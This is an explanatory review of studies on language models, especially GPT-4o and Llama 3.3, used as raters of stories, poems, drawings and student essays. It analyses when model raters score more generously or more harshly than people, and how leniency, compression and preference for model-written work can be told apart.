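# GPT-4o as a judge of creative work: why model raters give more generous scores than humans

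## What does it mean for a model to grade creative work, and to grade it generously?

People increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to grade text as well as write it. Researchers and companies give them stories, poems, essays and ideas that a panel of human readers would once have scored, because human scoring is slow and expensive. A language model used this way is called a model rater or, in many papers, an LLM judge. In many studies, model raters give higher scores than people give the same works, separate good work from bad less sharply, and favour text that a language model wrote. Much of that evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o.

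Calling a rater "generous" could mean any of these things, and a rater can show one without the others. To tell them apart, we need to know something about how models and people arrive at their scores, and we need a little algebra.

### From prompt to score

A model rater receives a prompt containing instructions, the work and a scale. The model writes a reply, and a script extracts the score. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o fifteen poems at a time and asked it to score each with a whole number from 1 to 5 and list them from highest to lowest. In a separate test, they showed it one poem at a time and asked it to choose among three classes: fit for the leading English-language poetry magazine, fit for a magazine that pays $5 to $10 per poem, or the kind that would appear on an amateur website and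 draw no praise. The model had to write out its reasoning before naming a class.

Other set-ups are simpler. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models mark school essays against an official marking guide. The models had to answer in a compact machine-readable format, and a limit of 100 tokens (word fragments) left little room for anything besides the marks. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the human raters, but asked it for a score from 10 to 50 instead of 1 to 5 and rescaled the scores afterwards. Some studies drop the scale and ask the model to pick the better of two works.

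The wording of the prompt can determine what a study can find. Sawicki and colleagues told the model to give the weakest poem in each batch a 1 and the strongest a 5. Under that rule the scores cannot all drift upwards, so the results show how the model orders the poems but almost nothing about its generosity. Batch size also matters. GPT-4o produced a complete ranking of 90 poems in only 3 of 20 attempts, of 30 poems in 17 of 20, and of 15 poems every time. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide, the models kept nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient in Portuguese (a rank agreement of .89, where 1 is perfect), but in English the agreement fell to .56.

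A model's score also depends partly on chance. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token; at 0 it hardly ever does. Sawicki and colleagues and Domanti and colleagues both used a temperature of 1, and Sunkavalli used 0.7. At these settings, the same poem can get a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next.

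### GPT-4o's versions and their status

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) presented it as a new flagship model that took in text, sound, images and video; the "o" stands for "omni". The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the August 2024 version ranked fourth of 69 models at its release and ranks 173rd of 248 today (Epoch AI, *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*).

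The name GPT-4o covers several models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three dated versions, from 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, which developers can request by date to keep the model's behaviour the same. The plain name "gpt-4o" pointed to the August version, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?* OpenAI's documentation described another name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so two studies that used that name months apart may have tested different models. Sawicki and colleagues used the May version. Domanti and colleagues collected their ratings on 18 December 2025 and give no dated version; if they used the plain name, they probably got the August one.

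Scores can change considerably from one version of a model to the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each from the same company, and the average mark changed in all five. The largest change was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with the newer version marking the same essays 133 points lower on a scale of 0 to 1000. The panel included no OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4o's three versions differ, but it does give a reason not to assume that they agree.

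Most people can no longer use GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had withdrawn the model once before, but brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work, including creative ideation, elsewhere. Developers kept access for longer through the programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the shutdown of the May version for 23 October 2026, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that this round of shutdowns went ahead. The August and November versions still run, but OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027 and recommends a small GPT-6 model, Luna, as the replacement. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat the poetry ratings on the same model through the ordinary API, and soon they won't be able to repeat any other GPT-4o study that way either.

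### How people score creativity

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982. Experts in a field each score a set of works for creativity, working alone, without knowing who made what and without any criteria from the researcher. Their scores are then averaged. Panels average about ten members, though Sawicki and colleagues give a range of two to forty. The lack of criteria is deliberate. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) point out that prize committees don't use a checklist either, and that in practice the combined opinion of people who know a field determines what counts as creative in it. Researchers often call the technique the gold standard of creativity assessment, and Cseh and Jeffries critically review that reputation in *A scattered CAT*.

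The Alternate Uses Task tests creativity on a smaller scale by giving participants a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object. In the data that Domanti and colleagues analysed, 81 psychology students had three minutes for each of two objects, a shoe and a fork. One of the more creative students suggested using the fork as a bridge inside an anthill, while a less creative one suggested painting with it. Unlike Amabile's experts, raters for this task receive criteria and training. Two raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 according to how uncommon, how remote from ordinary thinking and how clever it was. They agreed closely, but they gave 94% of the answers a 2, so even a well-trained human panel can use little of its scale.

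The choice of raters makes a large difference. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 205 students write three-line science-fiction poems, then gave the poems to ten published poets and 106 other students to rate. The poets' average score was 3.09 and the students' was 4.47. The two groups hardly agreed on which poems were good, with a correlation of only .22 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The students also agreed less among themselves than the poets did. For panels of ten, the reliability of the average score was .58 for students and .80 for poets. The exact size of the gap in scores is somewhat uncertain, because the published table gives one poem a student average of 6.88 on what was supposedly a 1-to-6 scale. For short stories, Kaufman, Baer and Cole found only a small difference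 between writers' and students' average scores, and a correlation of .71.

Lay readers can even rank poems in the opposite order from experts. Sawicki and colleagues took their 90 poems from an earlier study by Carolyn Lamb and others, which drew 30 each from a leading magazine, minor magazines and an amateur website. Lamb's untrained judges tended to rate the amateur poems above those from the leading magazine.

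None of these panels supplies a true score. Experts who use Amabile's technique compare the works in front of them with one another rather than with an absolute standard, as Kaufman, Baer and Cole stress, so a 4 in one batch need not equal a 4 in the next. Standards within a field also change over the years. The poetry study used place of publication instead of a panel, but that only sorts poems into three groups and can't show whether a given poem deserves a 3 or a 5. A rater is therefore lenient or severe only relative to a reference group. A model rater that gave the science-fiction poems an average of 3.8 would be lenient compared with the poets and severe compared with the students.

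### Three kinds of generosity in one equation

Once the reference group is fixed, a single equation keeps the different effects apart:

**model score = a + b × human score + d (only if a model wrote the work)**

The human score is the reference group's average for that work. The number a moves every score up or down by the same amount. The number b scales the differences between works. At 1, the model's scores differ as much as the human ones, and below 1 they differ less, which is called compression. The number d is a bonus for works by a language model, beyond any merit people saw in them. Real scores also contain noise, which the equation leaves out.

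Take four stories that people score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Human authors wrote the first and third, a language model the second and fourth. Here is what three simple raters would do with them:

| Rater | Scores | Mean | Highest minus lowest | Order | Model-written minus human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 | (reference) | 2 |
| Lenient (a = 2, b = 1, d = 0) | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 6 | unchanged | 2 |
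| Compressed (a = 3.75, b = 0.25, d = 0) | 4.25, 4.75, 5.25, 5.75 | 5 | 1.5 | unchanged | 0.5 |
| Favours models (a = 0, b = 1, d = 2) | 2, 6, 6, 10 | 6 | 8 | middle two tie | 4 |

The lenient rater is generous in the everyday sense. Every story gains two points and nothing else changes.

The compressed rater has the same mean as the people, so it would look neutral if only averages were compared. But it scores the weakest story 2.25 points higher than people do and the strongest 2.25 points lower. The two sets of scores cross at a / (1 − b), here 3.75 / 0.75 = 5, so the rater is generous to work that people score below 5 and harsh on work they score above it. Whether it seems generous overall depends on the sample. On the two weaker stories alone, it averages 4.5 against the human 3 and seems lenient by 1.5 points. On the two stronger ones, it averages 5.5 against 7 and seems severe by the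 same amount. A study of beginners' work and a study of prize-winners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The rater that favours models scores the human stories exactly as people do. Its overall mean is still one point higher than theirs, because half the stories are by a model and it scores each of those two points higher. The gap would grow with a larger share of model-written stories, so a preference for model writing can look like general leniency when scores for human and model work are averaged together.

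A gap in favour of the model's stories in the table's last column does not prove a bias, because people also prefer those stories here, by 2 points. The gap in a model rater's scores equals b times the human gap, plus d. For the compressed rater, that is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the same rater also gives the model's stories a bonus of d = 1.5, the gap returns to 2, the same as the human gap, even though the rater now favours models enough to put the second story (6.25) above the third (5.25). Comparing gaps without checking for compression would miss this bias.

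When the model chooses between two works, a cancels out because it adds the same amount to both scores, so a pairwise test cannot detect leniency. The bonus d remains, and compression lets a smaller bonus change the choice. People score the third story two points above the second. To reverse that choice, d must exceed 2 without compression, but only 0.5 when b is 0.25.

Luck in human scores can distort measurements of b on real data. Works at the bottom of a human ranking include some that were unlucky, so almost any second rater will score them higher, while works at the top will tend to fall. Sunkavalli compared model and human scores on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, out of 1000. These figures suggest severe compression, but Sunkavalli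 treats them as upper bounds because of this effect. Four sets of American school essays allowed a cleaner check because two trained people had marked each essay, so one person's marks could be used to sort the essays and the other's to compare with the models' scores. Compression held up on two of the sets and was absent on a third. On the fourth, a set of long narratives that is the closest of the four to creative writing, the models spread the essays further apart than people did.

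### What a correlation leaves out

Many studies measure a model rater's agreement with people by correlation, often rank correlation, which compares only the order of the works. Adding the same amount a to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive b, does not change the order, so rank correlation is unaffected by either. In the example, the lenient and compressed raters both have a rank correlation of 1 with the people. Their ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves, is also exactly 1.

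Absolute agreement measures how far the scores lie from the human ones. The lenient rater is off by an average of 2 points per story, the compressed one by 1.5, and the one that favours models by 1. But the rater that favours models has the lowest rank correlation, .95, because of the tie in the middle. On these four stories, the two kinds of measure put the raters in opposite orders.

Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays also show that correlation can hide differences in how generously models grade. All twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between .47 and .56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Quadratically weighted kappa, a common agreement statistic in essay scoring, penalises large misses, so it is affected by a shift in level. But a single kappa value doesn't show the size or direction of that shift.

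In practice, a and b can also affect the order of the scores. A lenient rater with a = 4 would need to give the four stories 6, 8, 10 and 12, but on a ten-point scale the last two both get 10, and the difference between them is lost. This is a ceiling effect. Whole-number scales can also erase differences between compressed scores, since 4.25, 4.75, 5.25 and 5.75 round to 4, 5, 5 and 6. A low rank correlation can therefore come from the limits of the scale as well as from poor judgment of the works.

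### Differences between works and differences between runs

Compression describes how close together a model's scores for different works are. It is separate from consistency. In papers, a "consistent" or "stable" rater usually means one whose score for the same work changes little from run to run. A rater that gives the first story a 4 in all of a hundred runs is perfectly consistent, but still scores it 2 points higher than the human raters do.

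Sawicki and colleagues had GPT-4o rate one set of fifteen poems ten times. The reliability of the averaged scores, measured by an intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation that comes from the poems themselves), was between .90 and .99. Reliability for panels of human experts is often .7 to .9. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because human judges each have their own tilt, while the model's ten runs share the same a, b and d. Any tilt the model has is therefore in all ten runs, and high agreement between them is no evidence against it.

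In Sunkavalli's study, every model marked every Brazilian essay three times, so the variation in marks can be divided by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% of the variation, differences in general level between models for 17%, and disagreements between models over particular essays for 14%. Only 8% came from models changing their own marks between runs, and much of that was due to the temperature setting. Setting the temperature to 0 changed no model's average mark by more than 9 points out of 1000. Averaging over many runs would remove most of the 8% but not the differences in level between models.

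Variation between runs still disrupts a compressed rater's ranking more than other raters' rankings. Its scores for the four stories are half a point apart, so if each score varies by half a point between runs, a single run can easily put the second story above the third. The lenient rater's scores are two points apart, so the same variation would leave its ranking unchanged. Averaging enough runs restores the compressed rater's order, but its averages will still span only a point and a half, compared with six points for human scores.

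## How much higher do model raters score than people?

Estimates range from almost nothing to nearly two points on a five-point scale, depending on the model, the task and the human raters. Two studies from 2026 report average human and model scores for the same works, so the difference can be calculated. The larger difference is for short stories.

### Llama and 115 readers

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from a Reddit forum where members write fiction based on one another's premises. They gave 100 other premises from the forum to five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3), and each model wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words. Human volunteers and a model rater then scored the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities.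 Neither was told which stories came from models.

The 115 volunteers included professors, students and people outside universities, and 105 of them were native speakers of Italian. They could stop whenever they liked, and together they produced 441 sets of scores, or about 2.2 per story. The model rater was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run. Each request to Llama contained one story and the definition of one quality, so that its score for fluency, say, could not influence its score for originality. Tutone and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times.

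On creativity, the volunteers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the model-written ones 3.27. Llama gave them 4.90 and 5.00, so all 100 model-written stories got full marks. The table lists all eleven qualities, starting with the one on which Llama scored the human stories highest. "Excess" is Llama's average minus the volunteers'.

| Quality | Human stories: people | Llama | Excess | Model stories: people | Llama | Excess |
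|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 4.90 | 1.74 | 3.27 | 5.00 | 1.73 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 4.86 | 1.69 | 3.54 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 4.77 | 1.57 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 1.83 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 4.68 | 1.55 | 3.18 | 5.00 | 1.82 |
| Value | 2.90 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 3.08 | 5.00 | 1.92 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 4.61 | 1.29 | 3.48 | 5.00 | 1.52 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 4.43 | 0.99 | 3.63 | 5.00 | 1.37 |
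| Authenticity | 3.27 | 4.42 | 1.15 | 3.50 | 4.97 | 1.47 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 4.34 | 1.30 | 3.23 | 4.98 | 1.75 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 4.20 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.53 | 0.50 | 3.12 | 4.07 | 0.95 |

Llama gave higher scores than the volunteers did on every quality, for both human and model stories. A preference for model writing can't explain the higher scores for the human stories.

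The novelty row best separates the general level of the scores from the effect of who wrote the story. Llama scored human-written stories 1.17 points higher than human raters did, and model-written stories 1.72 points higher. About two thirds of the excess on model-written stories therefore also appeared on human-written ones, and the remaining 0.55 points appeared only on model-written stories. Llama rated the model-written stories 0.70 points above the human-written ones, while human raters put them 0.15 above. In the earlier equation, the bonus d must therefore be at least 0.55, unless Llama exaggerates differences between stories (b above 1).

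On creativity, the same calculation gives an excess of 1.74 for the human stories and 1.73 for the models' stories, but the scale stops at 5, which left no room for a larger excess on the models' stories. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90, so it could score the models' stories at most 0.10 higher, and people had scored them 0.11 higher. To show the same bonus as on novelty, Llama would have needed to give the models' stories an average of about 5.56. Creativity and elaboration, the two qualities with the highest scores for human stories, are also the only two on which the excess isn't larger for the models' stories. Further down the table, where scores were further below the maximum, the extra amount for model-written stories tends to increase. Even the 0.55 bonus on novelty may be too low, since Llama's average for the models' stories there was 4.90.

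Some of the excess may come from the instructions. The volunteers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent". Llama's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and a decent story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The prompt probably also explains why the usefulness scores were so different. Tutone and colleagues defined usefulness as how well a story answers its premise, but Llama received only the story and the definition, not the premise, and was instructed to give a 3 when a text was too ambiguous to judge.

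The human averages have weaknesses too. Volunteers could read in English or Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the Reddit stories into Italian. People who chose Italian were therefore reading a model's prose even when a human had written the story. This could have narrowed the difference they saw between human and model stories, but it would not explain why Llama scored both so much higher than people did.

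### What Llama's scores follow

Llama also ordered the stories quite differently from the volunteers. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement on the human stories with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of story pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Tau was .23 for creativity, .31 for elaboration and .01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a tau of .23 means that the two raters agree on the order of about 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance.

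Tutone and colleagues conclude that Llama's scores did not correlate at all with people's. That is too strong for the human stories, where seven of the eleven correlations were weak but statistically significant. The human scores were also averages of only two or three readers, which are unreliable and would have lowered the correlation for even a very good rater. For the models' stories, the correlation on creativity can't be calculated, because Llama gave them all the same creativity score.

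The volunteers' creativity scores rose with their scores for all ten other qualities, especially novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Llama's creativity scores were most strongly linked to elaboration, the amount of detail and development in a story, and had no link to surprise. Llama may treat detailed stories as creative, but this is uncertain because the correlation depends on a small number of stories. Across all 100 human stories, Llama deducted only about 10 points out of a possible 500 for creativity and about 14 for elaboration, and it deducted none from the models' stories.

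Llama also gave higher scores to predictable writing. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and Llama's scores on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose. The link was weak for creativity and surprise but moderate for originality and novelty, where one might expect unpredictable stories to do best. People showed a slight tendency in the same direction, with correlations of −.23 and −.21 between perplexity and their scores for effectiveness and elaboration. Among the models' stories alone, the link between perplexity and Llama's scores was very weakly positive.

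Tutone and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which model this perplexity came from. Their results section attributes it to the model that did the scoring, but their methods section names a smaller relative, Llama 3 8B. If the methods section is right, the result concerns text that is predictable to Llama models in general, and is weaker evidence about whether this rater rewarded text that it could itself predict.

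### ChatGPT and four judges

In the second study, people made all the works, so a preference for model writing cannot explain any of the difference. Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, reused material from an experiment held in Strasbourg in 2015 and 2016. Participants had fifteen minutes to do one of three tasks on paper:

- draw a picture that includes three triangles, three squares and three circles;
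- get from the number 27 to the number 6 using at least two different arithmetic operations;
- write an interesting story containing ten set words, among them "cow", "zero" and "forgive".

Addis and colleagues selected ten works per task, all by professionals in the cultural and creative industries. Four judges had scored them in 2016 from 1 to 10, using Amabile's technique. Two were master's students writing theses on creativity and innovation management, one was an economist, and one was a professional artist who had worked in theatre and film. ChatGPT 5.2 scored each task's ten works together on the same scale, in 20 separate chats per task. The researchers simply asked it how creative each work was.

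The table summarises the scores that Addis and colleagues publish for each work. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the average scores, which measures how far apart a rater places the works.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Difference | Works ChatGPT scored higher | Spread: people | Spread: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 5.70 | 6.62 | 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
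| Mathematical | 4.48 | 6.54 | 2.1 | 10 of 10 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Verbal | 5.73 | 5.84 | 0.1 | 7 of 10 | 1.29 | 1.64 |

The difference is largest for the mathematical task, mainly because the human judges scored the calculations 1.2 points lower than the drawings, while ChatGPT gave both almost the same average. If the judges had been more willing to see arithmetic as creative, ChatGPT might have seemed no more generous on the calculations than on the drawings.

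ChatGPT's scores for the stories were, on average, barely higher than the human judges'. Addis and colleagues write that ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores in all three tasks and in every run, but their figures for the stories don't support this. A paired t-test on the ten stories gives a t of about 0.26, far from significant, and in one of the published runs ChatGPT's average was 5.70, slightly below the judges' 5.73.

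The average difference is small because large differences for individual stories partly cancel out. ChatGPT scored seven of the ten stories higher than the judges did, by an average of 0.9 points, about the same as for the drawings. It scored the other three lower, and one of them accounts for most of the cancelling. The judges gave that story an average of 7, and ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 runs. Without it, the average difference would be about 0.5 points. Ten stories are too few to tell whether ChatGPT is less generous with prose in general or happened to give a low score to one story that people enjoyed.

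A judge's 6 and ChatGPT's 6 may also rest on different comparisons, because each judge scored 360 works, most of them by students, while ChatGPT saw only the ten by professionals in each task. It isn't obvious whether this makes the difference between their scores larger or smaller.

### A narrower spread of what?

Addis and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's scores are less dispersed than the judges', which they count as an advantage. They compared ChatGPT's variation over 20 runs with the disagreement among the four judges about the same work, so this is not evidence of compression. ChatGPT's score did not change between runs for seven of the ten stories, including the one it scored three points below the judges.

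ChatGPT's scores varied from work to work about as much as people's did. Its scores were slightly less spread out than people's for the drawings and the calculations, and more spread out for the stories. ChatGPT also ranked the drawings in much the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of .89 between the average scores. The correlation was .54 for the calculations and .55 for the stories. On the drawings, then, ChatGPT comes close to the purely lenient rater in the earlier example.

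This kind of leniency can go unnoticed in a mixed panel. Addis and colleagues replaced one of the four judges with ChatGPT and measured the effect on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of agreement among raters. In about half of the possible substitutions, alpha was at least as high as for the all-human panel. But adding the same number of points to all of one rater's scores leaves alpha unchanged. Replacing a judge chosen at random would raise the panel's average by a quarter of the difference in the table, or about 0.2 points for drawings and 0.5 for calculations. This does no harm in a competition where the same panel scores every entry, but it matters if some entries go to a mixed panel and others to an all-human one, or if the organisers set a pass mark.

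### Comparing the sizes

A point covers less of a ten-point scale than of a five-point scale, so differences are easier to compare as a percentage of the range from the lowest possible score to the highest. Llama scored the human stories in the Reddit set higher than people did by 44% of that range on creativity and 29% on novelty. ChatGPT scored higher than people by 23% of the range on the mathematical task, 10% on the drawings and 1% on the stories.

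In the earlier comparison, students scored the same science-fiction poems 1.38 points higher than poets did on a six-point scale, or 28% of the distance from the lowest score to the highest. Llama scored stories higher than the volunteers did by about the same share of the scale for novelty, and by much more for creativity. Those volunteers were mostly ordinary readers. If experts are as much harsher on stories as the poets were on poems, the gap between Llama and an expert panel would be even larger.

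Both studies include short stories by people, but their results for these stories are very different, at 44% and 1%. The studies used different models, but nearly everything else differed too. Llama rated one story at a time, on a scale that set a fairly low bar for a 5. ChatGPT rated ten stories side by side, which encouraged a wider spread of scores, and its scores ranged from 3 to 8. A percentage from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to how generous model raters will be in another.

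### Leniency or an inclusive standard?

Addis and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's high scores could reflect a "more inclusive" standard. Expert panels have a history of undervaluing unconventional work, and a model may be less tied to the professional norms behind those judgments. The researchers say the scores could equally reflect generosity or a different use of the scale.

The mathematical task is the best evidence for their suggestion. People tend to associate creativity with the arts, and the judges' low scores for the calculations fit that bias. ChatGPT didn't mark the calculations down in this way. It gave one an average of 7.55, while the judges, who agreed fairly closely, gave it a 2. Perhaps ChatGPT recognised something ingenious that the judges missed, but it may equally have misjudged the calculation, because its scores for it were unusually inconsistent, with a 4 in one run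 and an 8 in another.

The rest of the data fit simple leniency better. A rater with a more inclusive standard should raise the scores of works that a conventional panel dismisses and leave the others roughly unchanged. ChatGPT scored nine of the ten drawings higher than the judges did, including the judges' favourite, which it gave 9.30 to their 8.50. On the stories, which offered the most scope for unconventional writing, it gave a 4 to one that the judges had scored a 7.

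Another test by Addis and colleagues counts against the inclusive reading. They asked ChatGPT to score the same works again, with separate marks for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the variety of ideas), originality and elaboration. These four marks accounted for about 94% of the variation in its overall creativity scores, and each contributed. A very original work with few ideas and little detail would therefore lose points, even though an inclusive standard ought to protect such work. Addis and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may undervalue radical simplicity for this reason.

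Scores alone can't show whether a model is more lenient than human judges or more perceptive, because either could produce the same score. A better test would track the works that a model rates far above a human panel and see whether other experts or later audiences come to agree with the higher scores. Until someone does that, leniency is the simpler explanation, because it doesn't require assuming that the judges were wrong.

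### GPT-4o on drawings

*Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach* reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's older model, tended to give higher scores than people did to 8,720 answers to the Alternate Uses Task, and that its scores were more widely spread. For GPT-4o itself, the largest direct comparison of score levels in this report uses pictures. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 pencil-style drawings, all based on abstract shapes. Trained artists drew 283 of them, and people without art training drew 265. The image generator Stable Diffusion made the other 452, about half of them from prompts that included a human participant's idea.

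Online, 255 people scored the drawings from 1 to 7 for how much they liked them, how curious the drawings made them, and the drawings' vividness, originality and aesthetics. Each drawing received at least 30 ratings. GPT-4o scored each drawing 30 times, with the same scoring instructions and a request to behave like a human participant. Neither the people nor GPT-4o had information about where a drawing came from.

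GPT-4o gave higher scores than people in all four groups of drawings. An earlier version of the paper, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), tested the overall difference and found it highly significant. The gap was present for drawings by people but largest for those by Stable Diffusion. Neither GPT-4o nor any other language model made these drawings, so the larger gap can't be explained by GPT-4o favoring its own work. Llama's novelty scores showed the same pattern, with higher scores overall and an extra increase for machine-made work.

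One analysis seems to contradict this: Rondini and colleagues combined the five scores into a single measure of creativity and found no overall difference between people and GPT-4o. But they estimated that measure separately for each kind of rater, which can remove a difference in average level before the two are compared. The same statistical model found that people and GPT-4o had different average levels. The combined measure is better suited to comparing how each kind of rater treated the four groups of drawings than to judging which was more generous.

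## Are model raters always more generous than people?

Model raters are not always more generous than people. On student essays, most give lower marks than people do, sometimes by a quarter of the scale or more. GPT-4o scored the drawings in the previous section higher than people did, but in its largest test on essays it gave much lower marks than people did. Whether a model scores higher or lower than people seems to depend on the model and its version, the instructions, the kind of work and how strict the human raters are.

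### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

The broadest evidence comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese developer Qwen marked 977 Brazilian essays and 1,400 American ones. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

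The table shows how far each model's average mark was from the human average, as a percentage of the full scale. A minus sign means the model was harsher than people. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only the Brazilian essays because the provider cut off access to it partway through the study.

| Model | Brazilian essays | American essays, average of four sets | American long narratives only |
|---|---|---|---|
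| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | −4.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | −5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 | −21.1 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 | −14.0 |
| Nova Pro | −6.3 | −16.7 | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7 | −17.2 | −7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | −24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 | −7.4 |
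| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 | −9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | −6.4 |

Only Llama 3.3 was more generous than the human markers on the Brazilian essays. All eleven models were harsher than people on all four sets of American essays. The averages of the two trained human markers differed by no more than 1% of the scale, so the choice between them would barely change gaps of 12% to 31%.

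Gaps this large matter wherever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, 56% of all the Brazilian essays would pass on their human marks but fail on Nova Lite's. Calibration on a sample of human-marked essays removes most of these failures.

A model's severity also changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the twelve on the Brazilian essays but near the middle on the American ones. Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to rate short stories, and its creativity scores for human work were higher than people's by 44% of the scale. Its scores were 3% above people's on the Brazilian essays and 19% below on the American ones. The instructions, scales and human raters all differed between these tests, so we can't tell why Llama 3.3's severity changed, but it isn't simply a lenient or a harsh rater.

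The human marks are a weak point in the Brazilian results. They came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the dataset gives one set of marks per essay with no information about who awarded it. If the websites' markers were generous, the models would look harsh by comparison. The differences between the models, which span 219 points out of 1000, don't depend on how generous the human markers were. The American marks come from trained raters and don't have this problem. But rewording the American marking guide changed the models' order considerably, so the exact ranking in the American columns isn't reliable.

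The audit's larger limits are that it included no OpenAI model and no literature. It also required short replies, which may have affected how harshly the models scored.

### GPT-4o as an essay marker

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 student essays written between 2015 and 2019, without showing it any marked examples. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reported an average mark of 2.8 from GPT-4o and 3.7 from the human markers. According to The Hechinger Report, people gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to three. The gap in average marks was widest, at 1.1 points, for Asian American students. They were also the strongest writers on average, so the fact that GPT-4o rarely gave top marks may account for part of that gap.

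GPT-4o's scores were much closer to people's in an Estonian study. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested the May 2024 version on 781 trial exam essays by ninth-grade students. GPT-4o marked each of nine criteria from 0 to 3 in a separate request, so an essay could earn up to 27 points. Two people had marked every essay. Their average was 16.08, and GPT-4o's was 0.46 points higher, or less than 2% of the scale.

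*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) also found that GPT-4o's scores were close to the human scores. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored the same students' answers higher than people did.

### Three film plots out of 150

One test on creative writing seems to show a model rater being extremely harsh. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and counted the human plots as creative and the others as uncreative. Only three of the human plots and none of the model-written ones passed the model rater's test for creativity.

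Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the rater because it did best among the models they tried. Claude first analysed each plot's strengths and weaknesses. Then, given the instruction "You are a rigorous reviewer", it scored the plot from 1 to 5 for each of background, logic, development and originality. To pass, a plot needed at least 4 for both logic and originality.

So few plots passed partly because each needed a 4 or more for both logic and originality. A plot with a 5 for originality and a 3 for logic fails, even though the marking guide describes a 3 for logic as "Generally coherent with minor issues". As a hypothetical example, if 14% of plots got a 4 or more for logic, 14% did so for originality, and the two marks were unrelated, only 2% would pass both. That matches the share of human plots that passed, though the real marks may well be related.

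Another reason is that Claude gave low marks. Even with a threshold of 4 on originality alone, it put most of the plots below it. Claude rated the human plots higher on average, at 2.69 compared with 2.02 for the model-written ones, but few of either kind came near a 4.

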